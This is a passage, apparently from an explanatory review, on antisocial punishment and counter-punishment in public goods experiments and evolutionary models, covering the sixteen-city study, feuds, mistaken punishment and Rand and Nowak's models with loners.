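| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
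| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions, and in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat average contributions were slightly lower with it. Without punishment, the students in Muscat contributed a little more than those in Boston, so they were not unusually selfish. With punishment, the Boston students contributed almost twice as much as the Muscat students.

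Antisocial punishment seems to work only partly by discouraging the cooperators who receive it. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus*, a review of research on antisocial punishment, that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received it did not go on to contribute less. Because the punishment was anonymous, they may have assumed that it came from someone who had contributed more and that they deserved it.

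Cities differed more clearly in how free riders responded. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its low contributors raised their contributions after being punished (a rank correlation of −0.87). Herrmann and colleagues suggest that free riders have less to gain from reforming if people also punish those who contribute, or that people in some cities may feel less ashamed when others punish them for contributing little.

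### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues then looked for features of the wider society that might explain the differences. They measured civic norms with survey questions about whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can ever be justified, and the rule of law with an index of confidence in the police, the courts and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law, and each association held with both measures in the same regression. Free riders were also punished more harshly where civic norms were stronger.

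They concluded that informal punishment and formal law work better together than as substitutes. If they are right, peer punishment is least reliable in places without working courts, where people most need an alternative.

Student samples from 16 cities are limited evidence for this. Zurich and St Gallen are both in Switzerland, so there are only 15 countries to compare. The regressions use thousands of punishment decisions and treat each group of four as independent when calculating statistical significance. But every group in a city has the same national scores, so more groups from Athens would add little evidence about the effect of the rule of law. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in societies that psychologists classify as collectivist, and with 15 countries it is difficult to tell which of several related differences matters.

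It is also unclear whether antisocial punishment causes low cooperation or the reverse. In the cities where students later spent the most on antisocial punishment, contributions were already low in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished. These students may have expected antisocial punishment, or something else may both lower cooperation and encourage antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how common cooperation was and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across cities. But its participants played in pairs, so the result may not apply to larger groups.

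Comparing groups within the same city avoids confounding by national differences. Herrmann and colleagues did this for 273 groups, controlling for each group's initial contributions and how heavily it punished free riders. For each extra point of average antisocial punishment in a group, its players contributed about 1.3 fewer tokens each in the later rounds. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of cities that antisocial punishment harms cooperation, though it is still a correlation.

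### Why people punish cooperators

Revenge is the explanation for antisocial punishment with the most direct support. In Fehr and Gächter's account, a free rider may punish cooperators either because he blames them for punishing him in the previous round or because he expects them to punish him in this one. Across all 16 cities, Herrmann and colleagues found that people who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker in two, and in the other seven it could have been chance. Participants did not know who had punished them, so these figures may understate how much revenge people would take on a punisher they could identify. Later experiments on counter-punishment studied that case.

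Low contributors may also resent people who make them look bad, which psychologists call "do-gooder derogation", but this does not seem to be the main motive. If it were, the most generous contributors should receive the most antisocial punishment, yet in most of the cities antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. That pattern fits better with the hardly antisocial motive of pushing people who contributed the same modest amount as the punisher, or only slightly more, to contribute more.

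Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression in a competition for status. In most experiments, each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target, even if the target is a cooperator. Changing this ratio can test the argument. If each token spent removes only one, the difference between the two players stays the same, and a player who only wants to get ahead should stop punishing.

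The results of this test conflict. In Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's experiment with Swiss participants, antisocial punishment disappeared when each unit spent on punishment removed one unit from the target, as the status explanation predicts. But in Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl's experiment with Dutch speakers from around the world, antisocial acts made up 28 per cent of all punishment when one unit removed three, and about 20 per cent when one unit removed one. The share was still 13 per cent when three units removed only one, even though punishers then lost more than their targets. In their one-for-one game, Claessens and colleagues also found no drop in the punishment of people who had not stolen.

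Anonymity is another problem for the status explanation, because a player whom nobody can identify gains no reputation for toughness. If people in these experiments punish cooperators for the sake of status, they are probably following a habit that helps them outside the experiment, or they care about being ahead even if no one else knows.

Either spite, meaning paying to harm someone without gaining even a relative advantage, or carelessness would explain why some people punish when it costs them so much relative to the harm it does. None of the 2,010 participants in Claessens and colleagues' study consistently punished only people who had not stolen, and just four matched the pattern of someone trying to improve their relative position at every opportunity. Participants who said they made decisions at random also tended to say they intended to punish people who had done no harm.

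Distraction and uncertainty make antisocial punishment more common. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, had participants memorise numbers while playing. Longer numbers made antisocial punishment more likely but did not affect the punishment of free riders. *The cost of noise* varied how random the effects of punishment were, and average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 units without randomness to 0.93 with the most. People can therefore punish cooperators without a settled wish to hurt them. However, neither distraction nor chance would easily explain why Muscat differed so much from Boston when both groups of students had the same instructions.

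### Do punishers come out ahead?

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave everyone poorer. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 104 participants from colleges around Boston. They played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which individual and common interests conflict. In each round a player could cooperate, which cost one unit and gave the partner two (or three, in another version), or defect, which took one unit from the partner. In some sessions, players could also pay one unit to make the partner lose four.

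Adding punishment raised the share of cooperative moves from 21 to 52 per cent when cooperation gave the partner two units, and from 43 to 60 per cent when it gave three. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the two-unit version the five highest earners never punished. The higher earners tended to respond to defection by defecting.

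Even when Dreber and colleagues looked only at how people responded to a partner's defection, those who punished earned less. They checked this because the players who punished most might have met more defectors. The experiment did not assign people to punish or refrain, however, so punishers may also have differed in other ways that affected their earnings.

Defecting in response to defection also works better in a pair than in a larger group. With two players, it hurts only the partner who defected. In a public goods game, a contributor who stops contributing in protest hurts the other contributors too, and they may then stop as well. Punishment can target the free rider alone, so it may be more useful in a group of four than *Winners don't punish* suggests.

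The games were also short, which limited what punishment could gain. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a pair could expect three more rounds on average. In the two-unit version, punishing a defector left the pair five units poorer than if both had defected, while mutual cooperation earned them two units a round more than mutual defection. Even if punishment produced immediate and lasting cooperation, the pair could expect to gain only six units for the five lost. In practice, punishment usually failed to restore cooperation, and sometimes the partner punished back.

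In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, partners played ten rounds together. At first, the groups with punishment earned less than those without, because they spent heavily on punishing free riders. They earned more from the fourth round on, and about 20 per cent more by the last. Among strangers, the groups with punishment earned more only in the last two rounds. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, a pairing lasted just over three rounds on average. The games differ in other ways, but if the Zurich partner groups had stopped after three rounds, they too would have provided evidence that punishment doesn't raise earnings.

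In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested a much longer game, keeping groups together for 50 rounds. The option to punish raised both cooperation and group earnings, as Engelmann and Nikiforakis recount. Gächter's explanation, reported in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, is that free riders learn early on that the group contains punishers. After that the threat is usually enough, and the group rarely has to pay for actual punishment. Order weakened at the very end, when, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, people risked free riding or punished with impunity.

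Differences in game length therefore explain much of the disagreement over whether punishment pays, because most of the costs come early and the benefits keep accumulating. But a longer game makes punishment pay only if punishment becomes rare once people cooperate. In Athens, contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without, so people would have lost more money over 50 rounds unless they eventually changed their behaviour. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also caution that the 50-round result depends on which punishment strategies the experiment allowed.

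Few experiments are long enough to settle the matter. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West of 237 basic public goods games from 130 papers. Only three of the studies ran for more than 30 rounds. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) found that a simple message appealing to participants' goodwill could produce high cooperation over many rounds without punishment.

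### Seven thousand people in 360 versions of the game

Most of these experiments change one or two rules at a time, so it is hard to know whether their results depend on the rules they leave fixed. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of punishment and whether players could talk. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game in matched pairs, one with punishment and one without. They ran 320 versions first, then used the other 40 to test whether the patterns held up.

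To compare earnings across such different games, they used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment but reduced earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, contributions rose from 74 to 82 per cent while earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance.

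These averages conceal large differences. In the second wave, where Alsobay and colleagues ran each version 8 to 12 times, punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. Punishment can help most when there is a lot of free riding to prevent. The online players contributed almost three quarters of their endowments even without punishment, compared with about 19 per cent for the strangers in Zurich and 38 per cent for the partners. Their high contributions probably explain part of the poor average result.

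The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could communicate. The next best predictors were whether the tokens started in the common fund or in private accounts, and whether players could contribute any amount or only all or nothing. The number of rounds ranked fourth. Longer games made punishment more effective, by an amount that depended on whether players could communicate. No game lasted more than 30 rounds, so even this experiment could not test whether the gains that Gächter, Renner and Sefton found over 50 rounds would appear under other rules.

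## Counter-punishment experiments: retaliation and feuds

In Zurich and in the sixteen cities, participants never learned who had punished them. Outside the laboratory, people often find out, and some of them retaliate. Economists therefore added a stage to the game in which players learned who had punished them and could respond. Punishment then increased cooperation much less, and in some versions the average player earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

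### How retaliation changes the incentive to punish

The risk of retaliation raises a contributor's expected cost of punishing. In the worked example, a five-token punishment costs her 20 tokens in total if the free rider retaliates in kind. If he does so with probability $q$, her expected cost is $5 + 15q$ tokens. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) found that people in groups that stayed together retaliated against 30 per cent of punishments. At that rate, her expected cost is 9.5 tokens, almost twice the cost without retaliation.

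Early in the game this should make little difference. With nine rounds left, each contributor would gain 72 tokens from reforming the free rider, and by the volunteer's dilemma formula she should punish 64 per cent of the time instead of 74. With two rounds left the gain is only 16 tokens, and she should punish 23 per cent of the time instead of 44. With one round left the gain is 8 tokens, less than the expected cost, so nobody should punish.

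The free rider also retaliates only against whoever punished him, although all three contributors gain if he reforms. Nikiforakis expects this to make the incentive to punish even weaker in larger groups.

If revenge scares the contributors into leaving the free rider alone, he keeps the 12 tokens a round that he gains by free riding, whereas each contributor gains only 8 a round from reforming him. If he is the only free rider, nobody else benefits from his revenge and he can't leave it to others, so the second-order problem that makes punishment scarce doesn't make revenge scarce.

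### One round of revenge

Nikiforakis recruited 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, for the same ten-round game as in Zurich. In the main sessions he added a third stage. Players saw how many punishment points each other group member had assigned to them, and could assign points in return only to those who had punished them. The players' identifying numbers changed every round, so they could not identify their earlier punishers and retaliate in later rounds.

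Strangers retaliated against 25 per cent of 136 punishments, and partners against 30 per cent of 91. When they retaliated, partners returned more points than they had received 41 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for strangers.

Among strangers, allowing both punishment and retaliation did little for cooperation. Contributions averaged 3.6 tokens without punishment and, according to Nikiforakis, 3.8 with it. The mean of his three session averages with punishment is 5.0, but both figures are far below the 10.4 tokens in a control session where nobody could retaliate.

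The partners' average contributions look better, rising from 3.5 tokens without punishment to 8.4 with it. This increase is proportionally as large as the one in the control session without retaliation, from 6.4 to 14.8. But contributions changed differently over time. With retaliation, they started at about 12 tokens and declined steadily, and more than half of the players gave nothing in the last round. Each control session had only three groups, so it gives a rough idea of the effect at best.

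People punished significantly less often than in Zurich, although they had more free riding to punish. Punishment was also less effective, with only 30 per cent of punished partners giving more in the next round, compared with 89 per cent in Zurich. Milder punishment can't explain this, because the average punishment among partners was heavier than in Zurich. Nikiforakis suggests that free riders saw how few cooperators were willing to punish, expected cooperation to collapse anyway, and so had no reason to give more.

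In one group of partners, three members contributed all 20 tokens in most rounds, while the fourth never contributed more than 13. The three rarely punished him, and from the seventh round on they cut their own contributions sharply. In another group, one player assigned 77 punishment points over the game, but cooperation did not rise, and he eventually contributed less himself.

*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), the published version of the study, likewise concluded that cooperators become less willing to punish, cooperation breaks down, and groups earn less than they do without any punishment. Since players left most punishments unanswered, fear of retaliation probably did more damage than actual retaliation.

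Less punishment does not always lead to more offences. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) studied third-party punishment, in which someone unaffected by an offence pays to punish the offender. Many offenders took revenge when they could, and the threat of revenge made third parties much less willing to punish. Yet selfish behaviour was exactly as common as when revenge was impossible. In a game that ends after one offence, free riders have no chance to learn that third parties have become less willing to punish.

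Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight* raises a more general objection to the design. If revenge is the only action available in a stage, participants may conclude that the experimenter expects them to take it.

### Revenge and enforcement in the same stage

Players could also use a second punishment stage to enforce a metanorm or deter antisocial punishment. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated these uses from revenge by varying what participants learned. In the experiment, 120 students in Rennes played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with six groups under each set of rules. In every version with a further punishment stage, players could punish anyone in their group.

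| What players learned after the first punishment stage | Further punishment stages | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Only how other members had punished each other | 1 | 16.2 |
| No details of who had punished whom | 0 | 15.5 |
| Who had punished whom, for every pair | 1 | 10.6 |
| Who had punished whom, for every pair | 4 | 9.9 |
| Only who had punished them personally | 1 | 7.2 |

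Comparing the rows gives two estimates of each effect. The opportunity for informed revenge lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens when players knew only who had punished them, and by 5.6 when they also knew how others had punished. Information about how others had punished raised contributions by 0.7 tokens without revenge and by 3.4 with it, but neither increase was statistically significant. With six groups per version, a moderate benefit from enforcement could easily have gone undetected.

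Players in Rennes enforced a metanorm to some extent. Those who had punished less than the others in the first stage received more punishment in the second, which conflicts with Kiyonari and Barclay's finding that people don't punish non-punishers. Perhaps people mind more when others fail to punish if they have to live with the result for 20 rounds. When everyone could see who had punished whom, light punishers assigned about 0.15 more points in the next round for each point they had received. But when players knew only who had punished them, heavier punishers assigned about half a point less for each point they received, so by these estimates revenge reduced punishment more than the metanorm increased it.

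Players still took some revenge when the punisher's name was hidden. When they did not know who had punished them but knew how others had been treated, they tended to punish whoever had been hardest on the others, apparently guessing that this person had also punished them.

### How a feud empties two accounts

In the version with five punishment stages, everyone saw all earlier punishments and could respond to them. Players assigned an average of 4.1 points each per round, nearly three times as many as in the ordinary game. Average earnings were negative in the early rounds and stayed below 20 tokens throughout, less than each player would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

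Denant-Boemont and colleagues traced one feud move by move. Four players had contributed 12, 8, 12 and 0 tokens. The first gave the free rider five punishment points, and he gave one back. She gave him three more, he gave her two, and she finished with another two. (The sexes are invented here to keep the players apart.)

As in Zurich, each point removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings from the contribution stage. Before the feud she had 20.8 tokens and he had 32.8. Counting only what they did to each other, her ten points cost her 15 tokens and removed all his earnings. His three points cost him 3 tokens and took about 6 from her. She ended the round with −0.4 tokens and he with −3. If he had not retaliated after her first five points and she had stopped there, they would have had 28.2 tokens between them.

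The fixed number of stages also gave players a reason to delay punishment. Nobody could respond to a punishment made in the last stage of a round, and players assigned more punishment points in that stage than in any of the three before it. Denant-Boemont and colleagues think that some of these points were delayed punishment for earlier behaviour. Waiting protects a punisher from immediate revenge, but by then the round has already gone through four stages of conflict.

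Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, removed this safe last move by letting the players' actions determine the number of punishment stages. Whenever at least one member punished, another stage followed, until the players ran out of resources. Anyone who punished therefore gave the target a chance to retaliate, but a group could end the conflict at once if everyone held back. Participants recognised the danger of feuds and mostly chose strategies that avoided them.

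Their restraint protected their earnings but did not make punishment profitable. *Feuds in the Laboratory?* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2008), the working paper for this study, reports that total earnings were not significantly different from those in games with no punishment or in games where punishment could not escalate. This is a much milder result than the losses in Rennes, perhaps partly because the Rennes students had to make five punishment decisions in every round, whether or not anyone had punished before. Kamei and Putterman suspect that people who are repeatedly asked how much they want to punish will punish more.

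### When both sides think they are right

A free rider who retaliates may know he deserved his punishment. Feuds are harder to avoid if both sides believe they are upholding a fair rule. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) define a normative conflict as a situation in which several plausible rules for how to behave exist at once. They created one by giving group members unequal benefits from the public good.

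As an illustration, suppose each token contributed to the project pays 0.55 tokens to each of two group members and 0.25 to each of the other two. If everyone contributes all 20 of their tokens, the first two earn 44 each and the other two earn 20, the same as they would have had without the project. A rule of equal contributions therefore gives all the gains to half of the group. Under a rule of equal earnings, the two who benefit less would contribute only five tokens each while the others still contributed 20, and everyone would earn 27.5.

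Ana benefits more and contributes 20 tokens. She sees that Ben contributed 5, assumes he is a free rider, and spends 5 tokens to punish him. That leaves her with 22.5 tokens and him with 12.5. Ben thinks he contributed his fair share and that Ana has attacked him and made herself richer than he is, so he spends 5 tokens to punish her. Both end up with 7.5, and each can accuse the other of punishing someone who followed the rules.

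Of the two punishments, only Ben's is antisocial under the definition based on contributions, even though both he and Ana were enforcing a norm they believed in. Better information would not help, because they already agree on what each of them contributed.

Nikiforakis and colleagues found that punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud when members benefited unequally. The possibility of feuds helped sustain cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled the gains. Unequal starting wealth can also make punishment less effective. In *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment*, punishment raised contributions when all members began with the same amount but not when some began with more.

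### Punishing people by mistake

Players who agree on the rule can still punish the wrong person if they misjudge what others contributed. Suppose all four players in the worked example contribute fully for ten rounds, but each contribution has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to the group as zero. The chance that a given player never looks like a free rider is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. So if the group punishes every apparent free rider, each player has about a 65 per cent chance of being punished at least once. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that chance is still about one in ten.

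The group can expect four false accusations over the ten rounds. Full cooperation earns the four players 480 tokens more than no cooperation. If one player responds to each accusation with a five-token punishment, the group loses 80 of those tokens, and if all three others do so, it loses 240. A victim who knows she contributed will see the punishment as unprovoked. If she retaliates against a lone punisher with five tokens, the group's loss from that mistake doubles from 20 tokens to 40.

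The more effectively punishment deters free riding, the larger the share of it that falls on innocent people. In a group of one free rider and three contributors, about 23 per cent of apparent free riders are innocent, and once the free rider starts contributing, all of them are. But if the group then stopped punishing, he would have reason to free ride again. If each apparent offence leads to a loss of 15 tokens, a free rider loses 15 a round and a contributor loses an average of 1.5. The difference of 13.5 exceeds the 12 tokens he would gain by free riding, so the threat of punishment deters him.

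In the experiments reported in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) found that people were quite willing to punish even when their information about others' contributions was inaccurate or worthless. When that information contained more than a little error, punishment failed to establish high cooperation and left groups worse off.

In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) had groups of three play 50 rounds with a 10 per cent error of this kind. Ordinary punishment still reduced their earnings. Harsher punishment brought earnings back to about the level without punishment, because the extra cooperation offset the cost of punishing. When players saw contributions accurately, harsher punishment consistently raised earnings. A long game was enough for punishment to raise earnings in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's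 experiment but not here, probably because mistakes keep happening after everyone has learned to cooperate.

### When further punishment helps

Higher-order punishment (any punishment for how someone has punished or failed to punish) is not always harmful. In *Can Second-Order Punishment Deter Perverse Punishment?*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006) periodically showed participants how much each member had spent on punishing above-average, average and below-average contributors, without identifying anyone. Participants could then pay to punish members for these records. According to Kamei and Putterman's summary, those who had punished high contributors received about three times as much punishment as those who had punished low contributors.

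Punishment of high contributors then declined, but punishment of low contributors also fell slightly. People who had punished nobody were punished least, the opposite of what a metanorm requires. Contributions and earnings were slightly higher than without the extra stage, but the differences could be due to chance.

Kamei and Putterman tested more directly which conditions matter. At Brown University, 324 students played 15 rounds in groups of four, under one of eight sets of rules. Six of these sets allowed some form of higher-order punishment, and they differed in whether players learned about all punishments or only their own, whether each round had an extra punishment stage, and whether the screen showed a record of earlier rounds.

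Only one of the six versions did clear harm. In that version, players learned who had punished them, could respond only to those people, and saw no record of earlier rounds. This was essentially Nikiforakis's design, and contributions again declined. Another version significantly raised both contributions and earnings compared with ordinary punishment. It let everyone see who had punished whom and let anyone punish anyone in the extra stage, while identities stayed fixed and the record carried over from round to round. The other four showed no significant harm or benefit.

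The record seems to account for much of the difference. Without it, players with full information about the first punishment stage never learned who had punished them in the second, so many waited until the second stage to punish. The record let them work out in the following round who had punished them. Adding it to this full-information version raised contributions and earnings. Earnings were also higher with a record when players knew only about their own punishers.

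Retaliation continued in the successful version but became selective. Players retaliated against only 5.6 per cent of punishments aimed at a lower contributor, compared with 20 to 60 per cent in most of the other cases that Kamei and Putterman examined. Punished cooperators were much more likely to retaliate than punished free riders, who usually accepted their punishment. Kamei and Putterman found little sign that players punished non-punishers, so a metanorm doesn't explain the success.

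Kamei and Putterman suggest that a public record shows undecided members that most punishment goes to free riders, which encourages them to side with the cooperators. Free riders who retaliate publicly also risk punishment from the rest of the group. Both effects depend on cooperators being in the majority, and Kamei and Putterman expect the benefit only where determined free riders are few. Their experiment took place at Brown University, an hour from Boston, where Herrmann and colleagues found less antisocial punishment than almost anywhere else they studied. In a group that regularly punished its cooperators, newcomers might learn from a public record to do the same.

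The Rennes students also had full information, yet one extra stage reduced their contributions from 15.5 to 10.6 tokens, though the drop was only marginally significant. Their labels changed every round, so they could not recognise repeat offenders or people who often retaliated. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* also suggests that being able to recognise others matters. Its participants had fixed numbers and could follow each other's behaviour throughout, and counter-punishment did not lower cooperation. Whether they could talk mattered more, as it did in the 360 versions of the game that Alsobay and colleagues compared.

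Timing may also matter. At Brown, players returned to the public good after at most two punishment stages, so contribution stages interrupted even a long feud. Kamei and Putterman caution that their results may not apply where people can suspend the common project until a feud ends. Even with a public record, Ana and Ben would not have known whether five tokens was a fair contribution. If the record wrongly shows a full contribution as zero, the whole group will blame the same innocent player.

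## Evolutionary models in which cooperators can be punished too

People in the experiments punished cooperators as well as free riders. For years, most mathematical models of how punishment evolves did not let agents punish cooperators, and in those models punishment often secured cooperation. When researchers allowed agents to punish cooperators too, most of the benefit disappeared. In later models punishment again supports cooperation, mainly when agents know each other's reputations or keep the same neighbours.

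### How a strategy spreads by imitation

An agent in these models follows a fixed rule, such as contributing and punishing every free rider, until it copies another agent's. The probability that agent A copies agent B usually follows the formula from Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' restaurant simulations, with one addition, $K$:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)/K}}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are their payoffs and $K$ measures how much chance enters into copying. When $K$ is close to zero, A copies B whenever B has earned more. When $K$ is very large, A might as well toss a coin. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, set $K$ at 0.5.

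In the worked example, a contributor who has spent five tokens on punishment has 19 left, and a second-order free rider has 24. These models usually count a full contribution as 1, so the five-token gap is 0.25. With $K = 0.5$, the punisher copies the free rider 62 per cent of the time, and the free rider would copy the punisher 38 per cent of the time. The difference is small, but it recurs whenever there is someone to punish.

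She does even worse against the free rider if she is the only one to punish him. He has 29 tokens, and she copies him 73 per cent of the time. If all three contributors spend five tokens each on punishing him, he ends the round with −1 token while they each have 19, and he copies one of them 88 per cent of the time. Punishment therefore spreads more easily once it is common.

Agents also explore by occasionally picking a rule at random, much like the mutations in Axelrod's simulation. If exploration is rare, almost everyone follows the same rule at any given time, and each new rule either takes over the population or dies out. In a population of 100, if the agent who tries a new rule earns as much as everyone else, the rule takes over 1 per cent of the time. If the agent earns more, the rule takes over more often. A modeller can use these chances to calculate how much time the population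 spends under each rule in the long run.

### Models in which only free riders were punished

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) asked how punishment could first become established. As in the work on pool punishment, agents could take a small fixed income instead of playing, and those that did are called loners.

Suppose groups of five play with a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 and a loner's income of 1. If all five contribute, each earns 2. If one free rides instead, the free rider earns 2.4 and the four contributors earn 1.4 each, so free riding spreads until everyone earns nothing. Loners then do better because they still earn 1. Once nearly everyone is a loner, two contributors who are the only participants in their group earn 2 each, so cooperation returns and the cycle starts again.

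The model then adds contributors who give up 0.3 to take 1 from each free rider. A free rider in a group with four of these punishers ends up with −1.6, while each punisher ends up with 1.1. The cycle stops when it reaches the punishers. Karl Sigmund, who worked on the model, described it in Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment* as a game of cops and robbers, which the robbers win when everyone has to play and the cops win when playing is optional.

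But the robbers could not retaliate against the cops. Those punished could not retaliate in the simulations by Chen and colleagues either, where the punishers were chosen at random. Modellers left out antisocial punishment because it seemed unlikely and irrational. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, from 2025, still presents as the standard model an optional game in which only free riders can be punished.

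### When anyone can punish anyone

Rand, Armao and colleagues were among the first to let agents punish cooperators, in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (2010). Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (2014), Hauser, Nowak and Rand report that adding antisocial punishment stopped cooperators from invading a population of free riders. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) similarly found that antisocial punishment made punishment much less effective at promoting cooperation in populations divided into groups.

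Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, returned to the game with loners. An agent contributes, free rides or stays out, and decides for each type (contributors, free riders and loners) whether to punish it. That makes 24 strategies, up from four in the earlier model. Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run outcome for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, assuming that agents explore very rarely. The table gives the average share of each type of agent.

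| | Nobody punishes | Only contributors punish, and only free riders | Anyone can punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Free riders | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

Allowing all forms of punishment returned cooperation to exactly the level seen without punishment. Contributors outnumbered everyone else in fewer than 2 per cent of the payoff combinations.

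This happens because punishment protects whatever most agents are already doing. With the payoffs above, a loner among four free riders who don't punish earns 1 while they earn 0, so staying out spreads. If the four free riders punish loners, the loner ends up with −3 and each free rider with −0.3. Similarly, when three loners punish two contributors, each contributor's payoff falls from 2 to −1, while each loner keeps 0.4. The three most common strategies were contributors who punished only free riders, loners who punished only contributors, and free riders who punished only loners. Each made up 20 to 22 per cent of the population on average and punished the type of agent most likely to displace it.

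About 40 per cent of agents had a strategy that punished contributors, and roughly four fifths of these were loners. It seems odd that an agent would decline to join a project and then accept a loss to harm those who joined. Julián García and Arne Traulsen addressed this in *Leaving the Loners Alone* (2012). According to Hauser and colleagues, they found that selection favours cooperation again if loners cannot punish contributors, even if free riders still can. Whether the pessimistic result applies to a real group therefore depends partly on whether outsiders can punish its members.

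Stronger punishment did not increase cooperation. Contributors made up more than 65 per cent of the population in only a few payoff combinations. In these, the public good was productive and a punished agent lost an average of 0.11 per punishment, compared with 7.45 across all combinations. When punishment was severe, any majority could use it to keep newcomers out.

In Rand and Nowak's model, punishment lowers average earnings without raising cooperation, so everyone would gain if all agents gave it up. But the first agent to start punishing again would then have an advantage. This reverses the usual second-order problem, since refraining from punishment is now the cooperative act and punishing is the selfish one.

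Rand and Nowak also removed the option of staying out, which left eight strategies. Free riders then took over almost completely. Half of them had a rule to punish contributors and half did not, but both halves earned the same because there were hardly any contributors to punish. Most laboratory participants play this same game, and they contribute far more than these agents did. Rand and Nowak infer that people bring to the laboratory habits developed in other circumstances, including ones where they could walk away.

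### Do people who opt out punish cooperators?

If that is right, many low contributors in ordinary experiments are loners who cannot opt out of the game. Rand and Nowak tested this in two online experiments. Participants played in groups of four, each person received 40 cents, and the experimenters doubled all contributions.

In the first experiment, 73 people could either play a game or take a fixed 50 cents, and 32 per cent took the money. Everyone then played a compulsory game with new partners. Those who had opted out contributed about 20 cents, and the others about 31. In the second experiment, with 196 people, the compulsory game included punishment, and participants stated in advance how they would treat someone who gave each possible amount. On average, those who had opted out of the earlier game were willing to spend 2.4 cents on punishing a person who gave as much as they did or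 more, compared with 1.2 cents for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they punished people who gave nothing.

Both results match the model's predictions, but they are weak evidence for its explanation. In the model, loners punish contributors because it stops contributors from spreading through the population, but no strategy could spread in a game played once by strangers. Someone who expects other people to behave badly might well take the 50 cents, contribute little and punish at random, however punishment evolved. Rand and Nowak accept that habits formed in optional games are not the only possible explanation.

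They also reanalysed the first round of the sixteen-city experiment, when nobody had yet been punished. In five cities (Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat and Riyadh), participants were not significantly less likely to punish people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution than people who had given less. Revenge can't explain this, so a model of antisocial punishment needs some other motive or advantage.

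### When agents explore often

The assumption that agents rarely explore fits slow changes in a society's customs, but people learning a new game explore much more often, as do many learning algorithms. In 2009, Traulsen and colleagues argued that frequent exploration helps cooperation because it keeps supplying new punishers even when punishing brings no advantage. In their model, too, agents could punish only free riders.

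Hauser and colleagues repeated the analysis with all the strategies available, eight in the compulsory game and 24 in the optional one. Their argument is easiest to follow in the extreme case, where agents explore so much that every strategy is about equally common. In a compulsory game with groups of five and the same payoffs as before, an agent that contributes loses 0.4, because it puts in 1 and gets 0.6 back.

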